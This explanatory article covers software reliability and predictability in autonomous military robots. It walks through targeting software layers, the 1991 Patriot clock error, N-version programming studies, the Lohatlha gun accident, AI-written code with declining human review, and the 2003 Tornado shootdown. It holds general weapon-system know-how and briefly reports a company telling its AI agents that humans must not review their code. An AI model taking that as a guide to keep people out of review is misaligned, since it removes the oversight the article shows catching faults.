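# Software reliability and predictability in autonomous military robots

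## What reliability and predictability mean for an armed robot

A military robot is a powered machine that senses its surroundings, works out a response and acts on it. An autonomous one can do this for long periods without human control, at least for some tasks. Armed forces use these robots to scout, clear bombs and shoot down missiles, and some carry weapons. In an armed robot, software connects the sensors to the weapon. Many engineers and defence officials find this software the hardest part of the robot to trust, partly because it may not work and partly because people may not foresee what it will do. These are separate concerns, though people often conflate them.

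*Autonomous Military Robotics* (Lin, Bekey and Abney, 2008), an early report on the problem for the US Office of Naval Research, disputes the belief that a robot will do only what its programmers told it to do. It argues that this belief dates from a time when one person could write and understand a whole program. Teams now write programs with millions of lines, and no member of the team knows the whole program. Nobody can therefore predict the effect of a given command with absolute certainty, because distant parts of the program may interact in ways that nobody has tested. Lin, Bekey and Abney (2009) repeat the passage almost word for word in *Robots in War*.

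The premise has grown stronger. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reported on guidance that took effect that September. When an AI system drafts the code, there may be parts of a program that no human author ever knew. The conclusion needs more care, because nothing meets the standard of "absolute certainty", and no single engineer knows every part of an airliner either. In practice, it matters how much a team with good tools can foresee and whether that is enough for an armed robot.

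The U.S. Air Force's *Report on Technology Horizons* (2010), by Werner Dahm, then the service's chief scientist, describes a problem with testing: a highly adaptive system can meet so many combinations of inputs that testers could never try more than an insignificant fraction of them. For example, twenty sensors with ten possible readings each allow 10²⁰ combinations, which would take about three million years to test at a million per second. Dahm wrote that engineers could build highly autonomous systems, but that without new methods of checking them the Air Force could certify only fairly low levels of autonomy. He told Air & Space Forces Magazine that developing these methods would be "the highest priority, for sure" for extra research money. He thought the work might take a decade or more, and he warned that adversaries might field highly autonomous systems without certifying them.

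These arguments differ because Lin and colleagues were writing about what people know of the code, while Dahm was writing about the number of situations the code will have to handle. Even a program short enough for one person to memorize can be used in more situations than anyone could test.

### Reliable, predictable, verified, validated

Reliability is the probability that a system does its task without failure, for a stated time and under stated conditions. If failures occur at a constant average rate λ, the reliability over a time t is e^(−λt). A robot that fails once per thousand hours on average therefore has a 99 per cent chance of completing a ten-hour patrol without failure.

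Software reliability depends mostly on the "stated conditions", because code does not wear out as a bearing does. Code contains faults, which are defects in the system. A fault may be harmless for years until conditions trigger it and the system behaves wrongly, which is called a failure. How often failures happen therefore depends on the operational profile, meaning the mix of situations a system meets in use and how often each occurs. A robot's reliability may change when it moves from a desert road to a crowded market, even if its program stays the same.

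US policy defines failure more broadly. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that governs these weapons, counts any inability to perform as intended or designed as a failure. The causes it lists include coding errors, human error, jamming, decoys and unanticipated battlefield situations, so a robot with flawless code can still fail. The directive aims for an acceptable level of unintended attacks while the weapon still carries out its mission, so a weapon can't meet that aim simply by never firing.

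Predictability is how well people can foresee what a system will do in a given situation, whether or not it is doing what it should. It is a matter of degree. In *Predictability and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, a statement to countries discussing such weapons under a United Nations arms convention, Wallach (2016) said that nothing less than a law of physics is absolutely predictable and that the degree of predictability could in theory be expressed as a probability. His definition also requires that the anticipated behaviour occur and yield the intended result. The requirement for an intended result unhelpfully mixes reliability with predictability, since a system can have one without the other.

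A land mine is predictable but indiscriminate. Lin and colleagues observed that its information processing generally amounts to a switch that closes under pressure. Anyone who knows the design can say what it will do when stepped on, and it will do the same to a soldier, a farmer or a child. A good fighter pilot is the opposite. Her squadron commander cannot say whether she will turn left or right to evade a missile, and would not want an enemy to be able to either, but he can rely on her to fly the mission, hit her assigned target and leave a nearby village alone.

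Engineers distinguish between verification and validation, which outsiders tend to treat as synonyms. Verification checks that a system meets its specification, while validation checks that a system meeting its specification does what its users need in real conditions. A mine that explodes at exactly the specified pressure passes verification. If its users needed something that stops soldiers and spares farmers, it fails validation, and repairing it would not help because it already works as specified. Armed forces do much of this checking through test and evaluation, the process of trying out a system and judging whether it is effective, suitable and safe.

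Moving a real weapon to a new setting raises the same issue. Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that the US Navy mounts on ships to destroy incoming missiles at close range. The US Army used a land version, called C-RAM, to protect bases in Iraq from incoming fire. It works much like the naval gun, but Lin and colleagues reported major concern that debris from a destroyed missile could land on civilians nearby. Evidence from ships that the gun met its specification could still apply on land, but evidence that it met its users' needs could not fully apply.

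Most verification methods require somebody to write a specification first, according to *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026), a workshop report on how to check such machines. A pressure plate can be specified with a number, but nobody has an equally exact specification for "combatant".

### Predicting one action and predicting a failure rate

Predictability itself covers two rather different abilities. One is to say what this robot will do next. The other is to say how often robots of this kind will go wrong. Suppose an army sends out a hundred of the robots described above, each with a 99 per cent chance of finishing its patrol. It should expect about one failure, and the chance of at least one is about 63 per cent. Nobody can say which robot it will be, or when, or what the failure will look like. (The 63 per cent assumes that the failures are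 independent, and a hundred machines running identical software may well break that assumption.)

The kind of prediction people need depends on their role. A failure rate is very useful to a planner deciding whether to use the robots at all, but an infantry squad walking beside one wants to know whether it will swing its gun round in the next few seconds.

The 2008 claim about millions of lines of code concerns single actions, or the effect of a given command. A second argument in the same report, about robots that learn, also concerns single actions. Lin and colleagues reasoned that if people could predict what a robot would learn, they would program it that way instead. This argument is persuasive for single actions but does not apply to rates. A tester can count how often a trained image classifier mistakes a lorry for a tank without being able to write down the rule the classifier follows.

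Dahm's point about untestable combinations also seems a little less final when the goal is to estimate a failure rate. Testers can estimate the rate from a modest sample of situations, much as pollsters interview only some voters, provided that the sample resembles the operational profile. That condition is hard to meet in war, because an enemy who learns which situations confuse the robot will create more of them.

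### From the sensors to the trigger

One example of an armed robot is a tracked vehicle with a machine gun, sent to watch a house that insurgents may be using. Lin and colleagues described the usual way to organise the software for such a machine, in three levels. The lowest, the reflexive level, reacts almost instantly to sensor readings. The highest, the deliberative layer, handles planning, learning, navigation and interaction with humans. Between them, a supervisory layer oversees the reflexes and translates the deliberative layer's commands into ones the reflexive level can execute. The broad scheme is still in use. An underwater inspection robot that Farrell and colleagues use as a case study also runs from sensing through perception, planning and control to actuation.

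The cycle starts with cameras, microphones, ground-movement sensors and thermometers. At this stage, software already sets the cameras' exposure, filters out noise and discards readings that look like glitches, so later stages never receive those readings.

Next, perception turns sensor readings into statements about the world, such as where the robot is, that an object is a wall, or that a man may be holding a rifle. In current machines, a learned component often does part of this. It is software, usually a neural network, whose behaviour comes from training data rather than hand-written rules. The program must also weight each sensor's readings by how reliable they are and combine them, and the result is always a probability.

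A small assumption in the software can determine whether a robot may shoot. In an invented example, the robot starts with a 30 per cent estimate that the man in a doorway is armed, or odds of 3 to 7. Its camera software reports a rifle, which it does eight times as often for armed men as for unarmed ones. Its microphone picks up a metallic click that is three times as common around armed men. Multiplying gives odds of 72 to 7, or 91 per cent. But the multiplication is valid only if the two clues are independent, so that among unarmed men, for example, the click does not make a rifle-like shape more likely. A cordless drill in the man's hand would explain both. If the programmer assumes the click adds nothing, the estimate is 77 per cent, and a robot with a firing threshold of 90 per cent may not shoot.

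The difficulty of perception depends heavily on where the robot is used. South Korea's SGR-A1, a fixed sentry gun for the zone that divides the two Koreas, has to recognise people, including at night, but it does not have to tell friend from foe because anyone who enters the zone counts as an enemy. The robot watching the house cannot identify enemies by location alone.

The deliberative layer does the planning. It decides where to go, by which route, what to look at next, and, if its designers allow it, whom to attack and in what order. It must check the estimates from perception against the rules of engagement, a force's orders about when its members may shoot. If several robots are present, it must also divide the work among them. Motion control then carries out the plan, both moving the robot and aiming its gun. The supervisory layer breaks "move to the corner of the wall" into headings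 and speeds, while the reflexive layer corrects the motors many times a second and stops the tracks if something steps in front of the robot.

The last step is weapon release. The software checks a list of conditions, which might require that the estimate is above the threshold, no friendly soldier is in the line of fire, the target is inside the permitted area, and an operator has agreed or at least not objected. If every condition holds, it fires. The cycle then begins again with a changed scene in front of the sensors.

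An error early in the cycle passes through the later stages undetected. Farrell and colleagues describe a common form of specification that shows why, in which a component guarantees certain results if certain assumptions hold. The aiming software might guarantee to point the gun within a tenth of a degree of the target, assuming that perception has supplied the right target. Engineers could verify that guarantee completely, and the robot would still shoot the man with the drill if perception had wrongly identified him as the target.

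### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The Department of Defense essentially defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Its directive also recognises a supervised version, in which an operator can step in and stop an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to attack only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected, such as a particular formation of tanks rather than tanks in general. Most weapons classed as autonomous need additional approval from senior officials. The directive does not cover mines, although in the everyday sense a mine also attacks without further human action.

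No definition of an autonomous weapon is generally agreed on. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argue that autonomy is a spectrum and that the useful question is how autonomous a weapon is. They attribute part of the 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic to the two sides using different terms.

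Weapons in service fall at different points on that spectrum, and some of the most autonomous are old. Phalanx and the Army's Patriot missile system date from the 1980s, and both can detect and fire at incoming threats faster than any human. Phalanx searches for targets, tracks them, evaluates the threat, fires, and assesses whether it has destroyed the target. Israel's Harpy, a drone that finds and destroys enemy radars, arguably met the American definition of an autonomous weapon in the early 1990s, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. The V2U, which Russia deployed in February 2025, can reportedly find, choose and attack a target without an operator.

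Drones with terminal guidance are nearer the other end. Software takes over for the last part of their flight. Early versions of the American Switchblade 600 had a human pilot until the final dive, and could keep chasing the chosen target if the radio link dropped. In Operation Spiderweb, the Ukrainian attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators picked the target groups on their screens, and the drones could carry on after losing the signal.

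Some weapons have no fixed place on the spectrum of autonomy. The Altius drone from the American company Anduril can run an entire mission by itself, but Just Security reports, from a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, that an operator makes the final call on each attack. The drone is semi-autonomous because of a design choice and an operating procedure. Analysts have disagreed over the Turkish Kargu-2 because its maker says a human operator performs its strikes, while a 2021 United Nations report described attacks in Libya without a data link between operator and drone.

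A weapon's legal category only partly indicates how much depends on its software. Even in a semi-autonomous weapon, software may track the target, time the shot and steer the missile over the last few hundred metres. If the tracker switches from the tank the operator chose to the bus beside it, the missile hits the bus even though the operator's choice was sound.

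## How programming faults become weapon failures

A tracker that switches from a tank to a bus may have followed the right vehicle on every earlier flight. Code does not wear out, so the fault was present on those flights too, but nothing triggered it. Mechanics can replace a worn gearbox before it breaks, but software has no wear for them to detect.

The trigger for a fault may be an input, such as two similar vehicles crossing in front of the camera. It may also be the program's state, meaning data stored earlier in its run, such as a counter that has grown very large. Faults that depend on state are hard to find because the same input can be harmless early in a run and dangerous later.

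Backup units protect less well against software faults than against mechanical wear. Suppose a robot carries two radios, and each fails on 1 per cent of missions for unrelated reasons. Both will fail on about one mission in 10,000. If the failures instead come from a fault in the program that both radios run, and both receive the same signals, they will fail together on one mission in a hundred, so the second radio gives no protection against that fault. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, from a NASA-led group, explains that duplicate hardware works well because parts wear out independently, but that this reasoning does not automatically apply to design faults in code.

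If an army buys a thousand robots that run the same software, every fault in that software is present in all of them. A single correction can fix the whole fleet, but only once it has been installed on every robot.

### The Patriot's clock at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks near Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. The attack also wounded 97 people, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*, and the Patriot batteries did not fire at the Scud. The standard account is *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. GAO investigators studied the Patriot's programs down to selected machine instructions and confirmed the Army's finding that the computer had lost precision in a time calculation.

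When the Patriot's radar detects something like a Scud, the computer predicts where the object should appear next, using its speed and the time of the last detection. The computer then processes only the radar echoes from a limited area, called the range gate, around that position. Finding the object inside the gate confirms that it is a Scud. If the gate is in the wrong place, the Patriot loses track of the missile.

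The computer's clock counted tenths of a second as a whole number, starting from zero when the crew switched the system on. To predict a position, the program had to convert that count into seconds, which amounts to multiplying it by 0.1. One tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one third has none in decimal. It runs 0.000110011001100… without end, and the Patriot's registers (the small stores in which it did arithmetic) held only 24 bits. GAO published the resulting errors and not the stored constant, but the errors match one tenth cut off after 23 binary places, which is about 0.09999990463. Each tick of the clock therefore lost

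0.1 − 0.09999990463 ≈ 0.00000009537 seconds.

In 100 hours the clock ticks 100 × 3,600 × 10 = 3,600,000 times, so the total error is

3,600,000 × 0.00000009537 ≈ 0.3433 seconds.

A third of a second matters a great deal when the target is a ballistic missile. GAO calculated how far the range gate would move:

| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
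| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

These distances imply a Scud moving at about 2,000 metres per second. Elsewhere GAO gave its speed as roughly 3,750 miles per hour, which would make the last shift nearer 575 metres. Either shift is far more than the Patriot could tolerate. It stopped tracking once the gate had shifted by 50 per cent, which happened after about 20 hours of running. Alpha Battery, which was supposed to protect Dhahran Air Base, had been running for over 100 hours.

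The Patriot's designers built it to defend Europe against aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about Mach 2, and to stay in one place for only a few hours so that an enemy would not find it. In the Gulf, crews kept it in place for days and used it against missiles flying at about Mach 5. The code behaved as before, but the operational profile had changed in two ways that made the software error larger.

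The Army had two weeks' warning. On 11 February the office in charge of the Patriot received Israeli data showing that the gate had shifted by 20 per cent after eight hours. The Americans had no such data because their commanders had left portable recorders unused for fear of shutting the system down. The shift grows in proportion to time, so officials could have calculated from the Israeli figure that it would reach the 50 per cent limit after 8 × 50 ÷ 20 = 20 hours. They did not, because they assumed that no American crew ran a battery for that long.

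The Army corrected the Patriot software and released the new version on 16 February 1991. On 21 February it warned crews that "very long run times" could shift the range gate, but didn't specify how long. Because wartime transport was slow, the corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. In the meantime, crews could have reset the clock to zero by switching the battery off and on every few hours, which took 60 to 90 seconds each time.

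Dhahran was partly a failure of communication, but the faulty calculation was the initial cause, since no warning would have been needed if the calculation had been correct. Even if the Patriot had tracked the Scud, it might not have hit it. The case is unusually simple. In the Patriot shootdowns of allied aircraft in 2003, for example, much of the problem was how systems and crews worked together.

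### Writing the same program several times

A second Patriot battery with the same software, switched on at the same time, would have looked for the missile in the same wrong place. Engineers had already proposed N-version programming to avoid this problem. Several teams write the program separately from one specification, all the versions run at once, and the system acts on the majority answer. One programmer's error then does no harm, provided the other versions handle the same input correctly.

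Some designers used two versions of a program and treated any disagreement between them as a warning. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the wing flaps and slats, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed too much for too long. Swedish railways turned the signals red when the versions disagreed. This method works where stopping is safe, so an armed robot watching a house can often hold its fire when its programs disagree. A missile defence battery that holds its fire lets the missile through.

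*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program for a simplified missile defence system. The program had to check radar echoes against fifteen conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another, and each program had to pass 200 randomly generated tests before it entered the experiment.

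Knight and Leveson then ran each of the students' 27 programs on the same million random cases and compared the answers with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests. Six programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99 per cent of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million cases. If the failures had been independent, the individual failure rates would have produced only about 126 such cases. On two cases, eight programs failed at once.

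The faults behind these failures were ordinary human mistakes. One part of the task was to decide whether three points lie on a straight line, which a program can do by measuring the angle they form at one of the points. The angle may be zero or 180 degrees, depending on which point is in the middle, and more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the computer rounds its numbers. People who work separately still tend to find the same parts of a problem hard, and roughly half of the faults turned up in two or more programs. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group made several of the same mistakes as others.

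Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, the method's leading advocate, and several of his former students attacked the experiment. They called the process casual and the programmers "classroom programmers". They also objected that the task was small, with a six-page specification and as few as 327 lines of code, and that 200 tests were too few. They argued that a stricter procedure would have removed most of the shared faults. In their own experiment with six programs, they had found only one identical pair among 82 faults before acceptance.

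Knight and Leveson answered the last point well in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Counting identical faults does not show how often programs fail together, because different faults can produce wrong answers on the same input. The Los Angeles group had not published a test of independence. NASA had published one, using 20 programs produced by a method close to the one the critics recommended. Its team, which included one of those critics, also found that the failures were not independent.

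The objections about scale and students are harder to dismiss. Knight and Leveson accepted that their result might not extend to other programs and that all the university experiments, including their own, had limits. They pointed out that the rival program, at about 1,300 lines, was also tiny by industrial standards, but how large professional programs behave remains an open question.

They also did not conclude that voting is useless. On average, one of their programs failed on 0.0007 of the inputs, or 700 in a million, while a group of three failed on about 40 in a million. But if three programs with that failure rate failed independently, at least two would fail together on only about 3 × 0.0007² of the inputs, or 1.5 in a million. A designer who assumed independence would therefore have expected the group to be more than twenty times as reliable as it was. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental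 Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli go further and argue that no experiment could justify assuming independence for extremely reliable systems.

The main practical objection to N-version programming used to be cost, because three programs cost about three times as much as one. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with the method again now that language models write programs cheaply. But if one model writes all the versions, they may well share more faults than the 27 students' programs did.

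### The gun at Lohatlha

Computerised weapons can also go wrong for reasons unrelated to code. On 12 October 2007, eight 35 mm anti-aircraft guns stood in a row, twenty metres apart, at the South African Army's training centre at Lohatlha. The gun on the far right jammed, and technicians repaired it while the others kept firing. When its crew started again, the gun swung all the way to the left and fired along the row. The defence minister told parliament that nine people had died and 15 were injured (Lekota 2007, *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka*), although early reports counted 14 injured.

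Within days, ITWeb, a South African technology news site, reported that the defence force was looking into a possible software glitch, although the force's spokesman said that people there assumed the problem was mechanical. Richard Young, an engineer whose company had worked on air-defence upgrades in the 1990s, told the site that he had seen a gun go out of control several times during trials. He had also heard that the manufacturer warned against putting this model under fully automatic control. Coverage abroad was simpler, with Time describing "robotic cannons" that could find their own targets.

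Lekota's statement did not fit that description well. The crews had set the guns to manual mode that day. In manual mode, crews aim the gun and clamp the barrel in place, whereas in electric mode the barrel moves within limits set by a computer.

In January 2008 the army's board of inquiry blamed a mechanical failure. *Lekota: Lohatla deaths were an accident* (Semono, 2008) reports the board's finding that a connection between the hand-drive selector lever and the gearbox that turns the gun had broken. Ten of the army's 48 guns of this type had sheared pins. A pin had also failed on a similar gun in another country, and the manufacturer had not told South Africa. *Software acquitted* (Engelbrecht, 2008) reports that the police investigation also found a mechanical error and ruled out negligence.

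The ten sheared pins are good evidence for the mechanical explanation. Metal parts commonly fail like this, with some broken and others intact. A coding fault would have been present in every gun running the same program.

Young still thought somebody had been negligent. He told Engelbrecht that the gun seemed to lack its end-stops, physical blocks that keep it from turning outside a set arc and disconnect its electrical and hydraulic systems. If he was right, a broken pin may have made the gun turn, but it could point at the other crews because the end-stops were missing. Pieter Groenewald, an opposition politician, raised a similar question about the fixed pins that should have limited the firing area. In Politicsweb's *Release Lohatlha report*, he demanded that a later defence minister publish the inquiry's report, which was by then complete but still secret.

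Even the number of shots is uncertain. Lekota's published statement gives 15 to 20 in under a second, while Engelbrecht's summary of what Lekota told parliament gives eight in two seconds. The finding of a mechanical fault is probably correct, but outsiders cannot check how the board ruled out software the way they can check GAO's arithmetic on the Patriot.

### Code written by AI

Human programmers wrote the Patriot's clock routine and the 27 student programs, but AI systems now write much of the new code at many companies, and the Pentagon's 2026 guidance anticipates their use in defence software too. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is one of the most detailed records of such a change. It covers 802 developers at a company that sells customer-support software, from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer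 told engineers to use AI to double their output, measured in pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues normally review before accepting them.

Output per active developer did double, from about 21 pull requests a month to 44. By the end, the company labelled about 90 per cent of pull requests as written by AI. Human review did not keep pace:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By the end |
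|---|---|---|
| any human review | 89% | 68% |
| a human review containing a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

He and colleagues found no sudden fall in quality. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These findings are evidence against the fear that AI-written code breaks immediately. Bug fixes per developer grew faster than pull requests overall, but the data could not show whether the bugs were old or new.

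These measures would miss a fault like the Patriot's, however. Developers undo a change when somebody notices a problem, and the check on bug fixes covered only the 7 or 14 days after a change. The Patriot's clock error did no noticeable harm until crews ran the system for much longer than its designers had planned. He et al. acknowledge that their measures miss defects, incidents and maintenance problems.

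Earlier research on AI programming tools is mixed. Some studies found that the tools made programs more complex or left more work for later, and that developers rewrote agent-written code more often than human code. But a controlled experiment found that developers had no more trouble extending programs written with AI help than those written without it. None of these findings provides a defect rate for weapon software, which developers would normally test far more heavily than a customer-support product.

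Human review of code has declined at more than one company. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations with AI projects. People reviewed about 80 per cent of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, and typically about 8 percentage points fewer of those that did. By June 2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36 per cent of their early-2024 level for AI-assisted changes and 46 per cent for the rest.

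Using AI to review code may not solve this. In a survey reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers said AI review improved quality and speed, but those who used it had no less difficulty keeping up. One company, StrongDM, instructs its AI agents that humans must not review the code.

Reviewing code also helps a team understand its own program, so it can fix faults faster when they appear in the field. The Patriot office, which had engineers assigned to maintain the code, had a corrected version ready five days after the Israeli data arrived. A team that had approved most of its code without reading it might well take longer.

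## How connected systems behave in ways nobody planned

A team that knows its own program thoroughly can still fail to predict what a robot will do, because the robot also runs programs from other teams. One company may write the software that recognises vehicles, another the motor control and a third the radio link. Each company can show that its part meets its specification, but a specification seldom lists all the assumptions its developers made about the other parts.

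The tracked robot watching a house can aim at the wrong place even when every part works as specified. For example, the map may give heights in feet while the aiming software reads them as metres. Timing can also cause errors. If the camera software needs half a second to locate a car moving at 15 metres per second, and the aiming software treats that position as current, the gun will point 7.5 metres behind the car.

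Robots that share data can also reinforce each other's mistakes. For example, a second robot might report a gunman in the wrong house because jamming has thrown its satellite positioning slightly off. The first robot adds the report to its map and sends the map back, and the second robot's software treats this as confirmation from another source. The robots can pass the mistake back and forth, in what engineers call a feedback loop, until both assign it a probability near 100 per cent.

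Real equipment can also interfere with itself. Air defence radars send a radio request to an approaching aircraft, and a transponder on board replies automatically to identify it as friendly. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reported on an Army briefing about earlier tests and exercises in which so many requests arrived that they jammed the transponders, although any one request would have been harmless. Philip Coyle, a former Pentagon test director, found in 1995 that the services used different message formats, terminology and methods of matching one radar's targets with another's.

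The number of possible interactions grows much faster than the number of components. Twenty components make 20 × 19 ÷ 2 = 190 pairs and 20 × 19 × 18 ÷ 6 = 1,140 groups of three. If each component can be on or off, there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 configurations. At one test an hour, day and night, testing every pair would take about eight days, every group of three about seven weeks, and every configuration about 120 years. Most combinations are harmless, since otherwise complicated machines wouldn't work, but counting the combinations doesn't identify the dangerous ones.

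Testing every pair of factors can miss a failure that requires three at once. In *The Pentagon's Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma*, Schmidt and Guertin (2025), who both formerly ran the Pentagon's operational test office, give the example of a mission that fails because a particular drone cannot connect through a particular network under a particular condition. The drone might work on that network in good conditions, and on another network in bad ones.

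Software may also interact with its surroundings in ways nobody planned. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) describes the first Pacific deployment of the F-22 fighter. When eight of the jets crossed the International Date Line, all their onboard computer systems shut down. The designers obviously knew about the date line, but their testing had not revealed how crossing it would affect the software.

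### Drone boats off California

In July 2025, the US Navy was testing autonomous boats off the California coast when one stalled. While officials worked on a software problem, a second boat hit the stalled boat's starboard side, went over its deck and landed back in the water. Reuters obtained videos of the collision and reported that two rival companies, Saronic and BlackSea Technologies, had built the boats. From the footage, The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) identified the stalled boat as probably Saronic's and the moving one as probably BlackSea's.

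A few weeks earlier, on 23 June, a support boat was towing another BlackSea vessel when the vessel suddenly accelerated and capsized the boat. The captain was thrown into the water but was unhurt. According to The Maritime Executive, someone had accidentally sent a command that started the vessel's engine.

A source with direct knowledge told Reuters that both incidents were caused by a mixture of software failures and human error. The source said communication had broken down between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software. Outside suppliers, including L3Harris, provided that software. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit later suspended a contract with L3Harris worth nearly $20 million. L3Harris said it stood behind its product. The Navy and both boatbuilders declined to comment.

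That is thin evidence for a specific cause, since it comes from one anonymous person, and nobody has publicly explained why the second boat failed to avoid a stationary object. Still, this type of breakdown is easy to picture. The autonomy software might send no new commands when a boat should wait, while the boat's own controller holds the last speed it received until another command arrives. The boat would then keep moving even though both programs were following their specifications.

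Human error and poor design of connected software can both contribute to the same accident. The command to start the engine was accidental, but the boat was under tow, which is an unusual state, and a better interface might have blocked the command.

### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in his book *Normal Accidents* that some technologies will keep producing serious accidents, however hard people try to prevent them, because they combine interactive complexity with tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that parts affect one another in ways that the designers did not plan and the operators cannot readily see. Tight coupling means that one failure quickly causes another, leaving little time for anyone to step in. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, whereas a university is complex but loosely coupled, so there is usually time to fix a problem such as a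 timetable clash.

Perrow's main example was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. As Scharre retells it, a leaking seal let moisture into an unrelated system, which shut off two pumps that cooled the reactor. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve closed, which blocked their water. A repair tag for other equipment hid the light that would have shown the valve was closed. The reactor shut itself down but stayed hot, and pressure rose until a relief valve opened. The relief valve then stuck open and let cooling water escape, and its indicator light failed.

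All this took 13 seconds. In a control room with about 2,000 alarms, the operators took eight minutes to find the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to find the stuck one. Each fault was unremarkable on its own. Perrow thought the essence of a normal accident was "the interaction of multiple failures that are not in a direct operational sequence".

His claim that such accidents are inevitable is weaker than it sounds, because anything with a fixed chance of happening on each use will almost certainly happen eventually, even in a simple machine. At one chance in a million per use, the probability of at least one accident reaches 95 per cent after three million uses. The more troubling part of the theory is that nobody may know the chance beforehand, because nobody has listed the combinations of faults that would cause the accident. A commander can accept a known risk of one in a million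 much more easily than a risk that might be one in a million or one in a thousand.

Scharre applied the theory to autonomous weapons by asking how much harm a failing weapon could do before a person corrected it. This damage potential, as he called it, depends on the warhead, the ammunition, the area the weapon can reach and the time before anyone can stop it. He compared two weapons that home in on radars. The American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a known or likely target, while Israel's Harpy drone can search for more than two and a half hours. If the same fault made both weapons mistake friendly radars for hostile ones, the Harpy would have over 30 times as long to find a friendly radar. A reusable drone with several missiles could also repeat the mistake until it had fired them all.

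Scharre argued that an army should add up the damage that all the weapons of the same type in use could do, because identical machines are likely to share a flaw. A common-mode failure occurs when several units fail at once from the same cause. At Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in 2011, one tsunami disabled 12 of the 13 backup generators. In a fleet of robots, the cause could be a particular date, an enemy's jamming signal or a faulty update.

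This danger doesn't show up in average failure rates. The hundred patrol robots in the earlier example each have a 1 per cent chance of failing on a patrol, so on average one fails per patrol. If they fail independently, the chance of ten or more failing on the same patrol is about one in 13 million. If they all fail under the same condition, and that condition arises on 1 per cent of patrols, the average is still one failure per patrol, but the chance of losing control of all hundred at once is 1 per cent.

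Scharre thought that human variety protects armies from disasters like this, because thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make the same mistake at the same moment. That is broadly right, although training can make soldiers' mistakes more alike, as can seeing the same wrong information on a screen.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. A single coding error, like the one behind the 1991 failure at Dhahran, does not seem to be the main explanation for either shootdown. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry into the first shootdown, which happened at 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March.

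The Tornado, a British fighter-bomber, was returning to its base in Kuwait with another aircraft. It followed the published speeds and heights and had just begun to descend. A Patriot crew below was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. The Patriot's computer compared the Tornado's flight path with its criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. Those criteria were very broad because the programmers had based them on many types of missile from around the world, not just the ones Iraq was likely to have. The descending Tornado met the criteria, and a symbol on the crew's screen showed it as a missile coming straight at them.

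The identification friend or foe (IFF) system should have corrected this. The battery sent a request in Mode 4, the encrypted form, and got no reply. Ground crew had checked the Tornado's IFF equipment before the engines started, but the inquiry found no firm evidence that it answered any request during the mission. The most likely reason was a power failure, which the cockpit instruments may not have shown. There were procedures for flying without IFF, but a crew that thought its equipment was working would have had no reason to follow them.

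Coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted code, Mode 1, but nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes into this battery. The battery had trouble getting them, possibly because its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States. The inquiry concluded that the missing codes made the accident more likely, but they may not have made much difference. If the Tornado's whole transponder had lost power, the aircraft could not have answered in Mode 1 either.

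The missing equipment also left the crew without a full picture of the aircraft around them. They could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry called this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working on its own, not that it chose its own targets. The crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. The Army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system, and the rules of engagement let them fire in self-defence. They fired, and the missile killed both men aboard the Tornado. If the battery's crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

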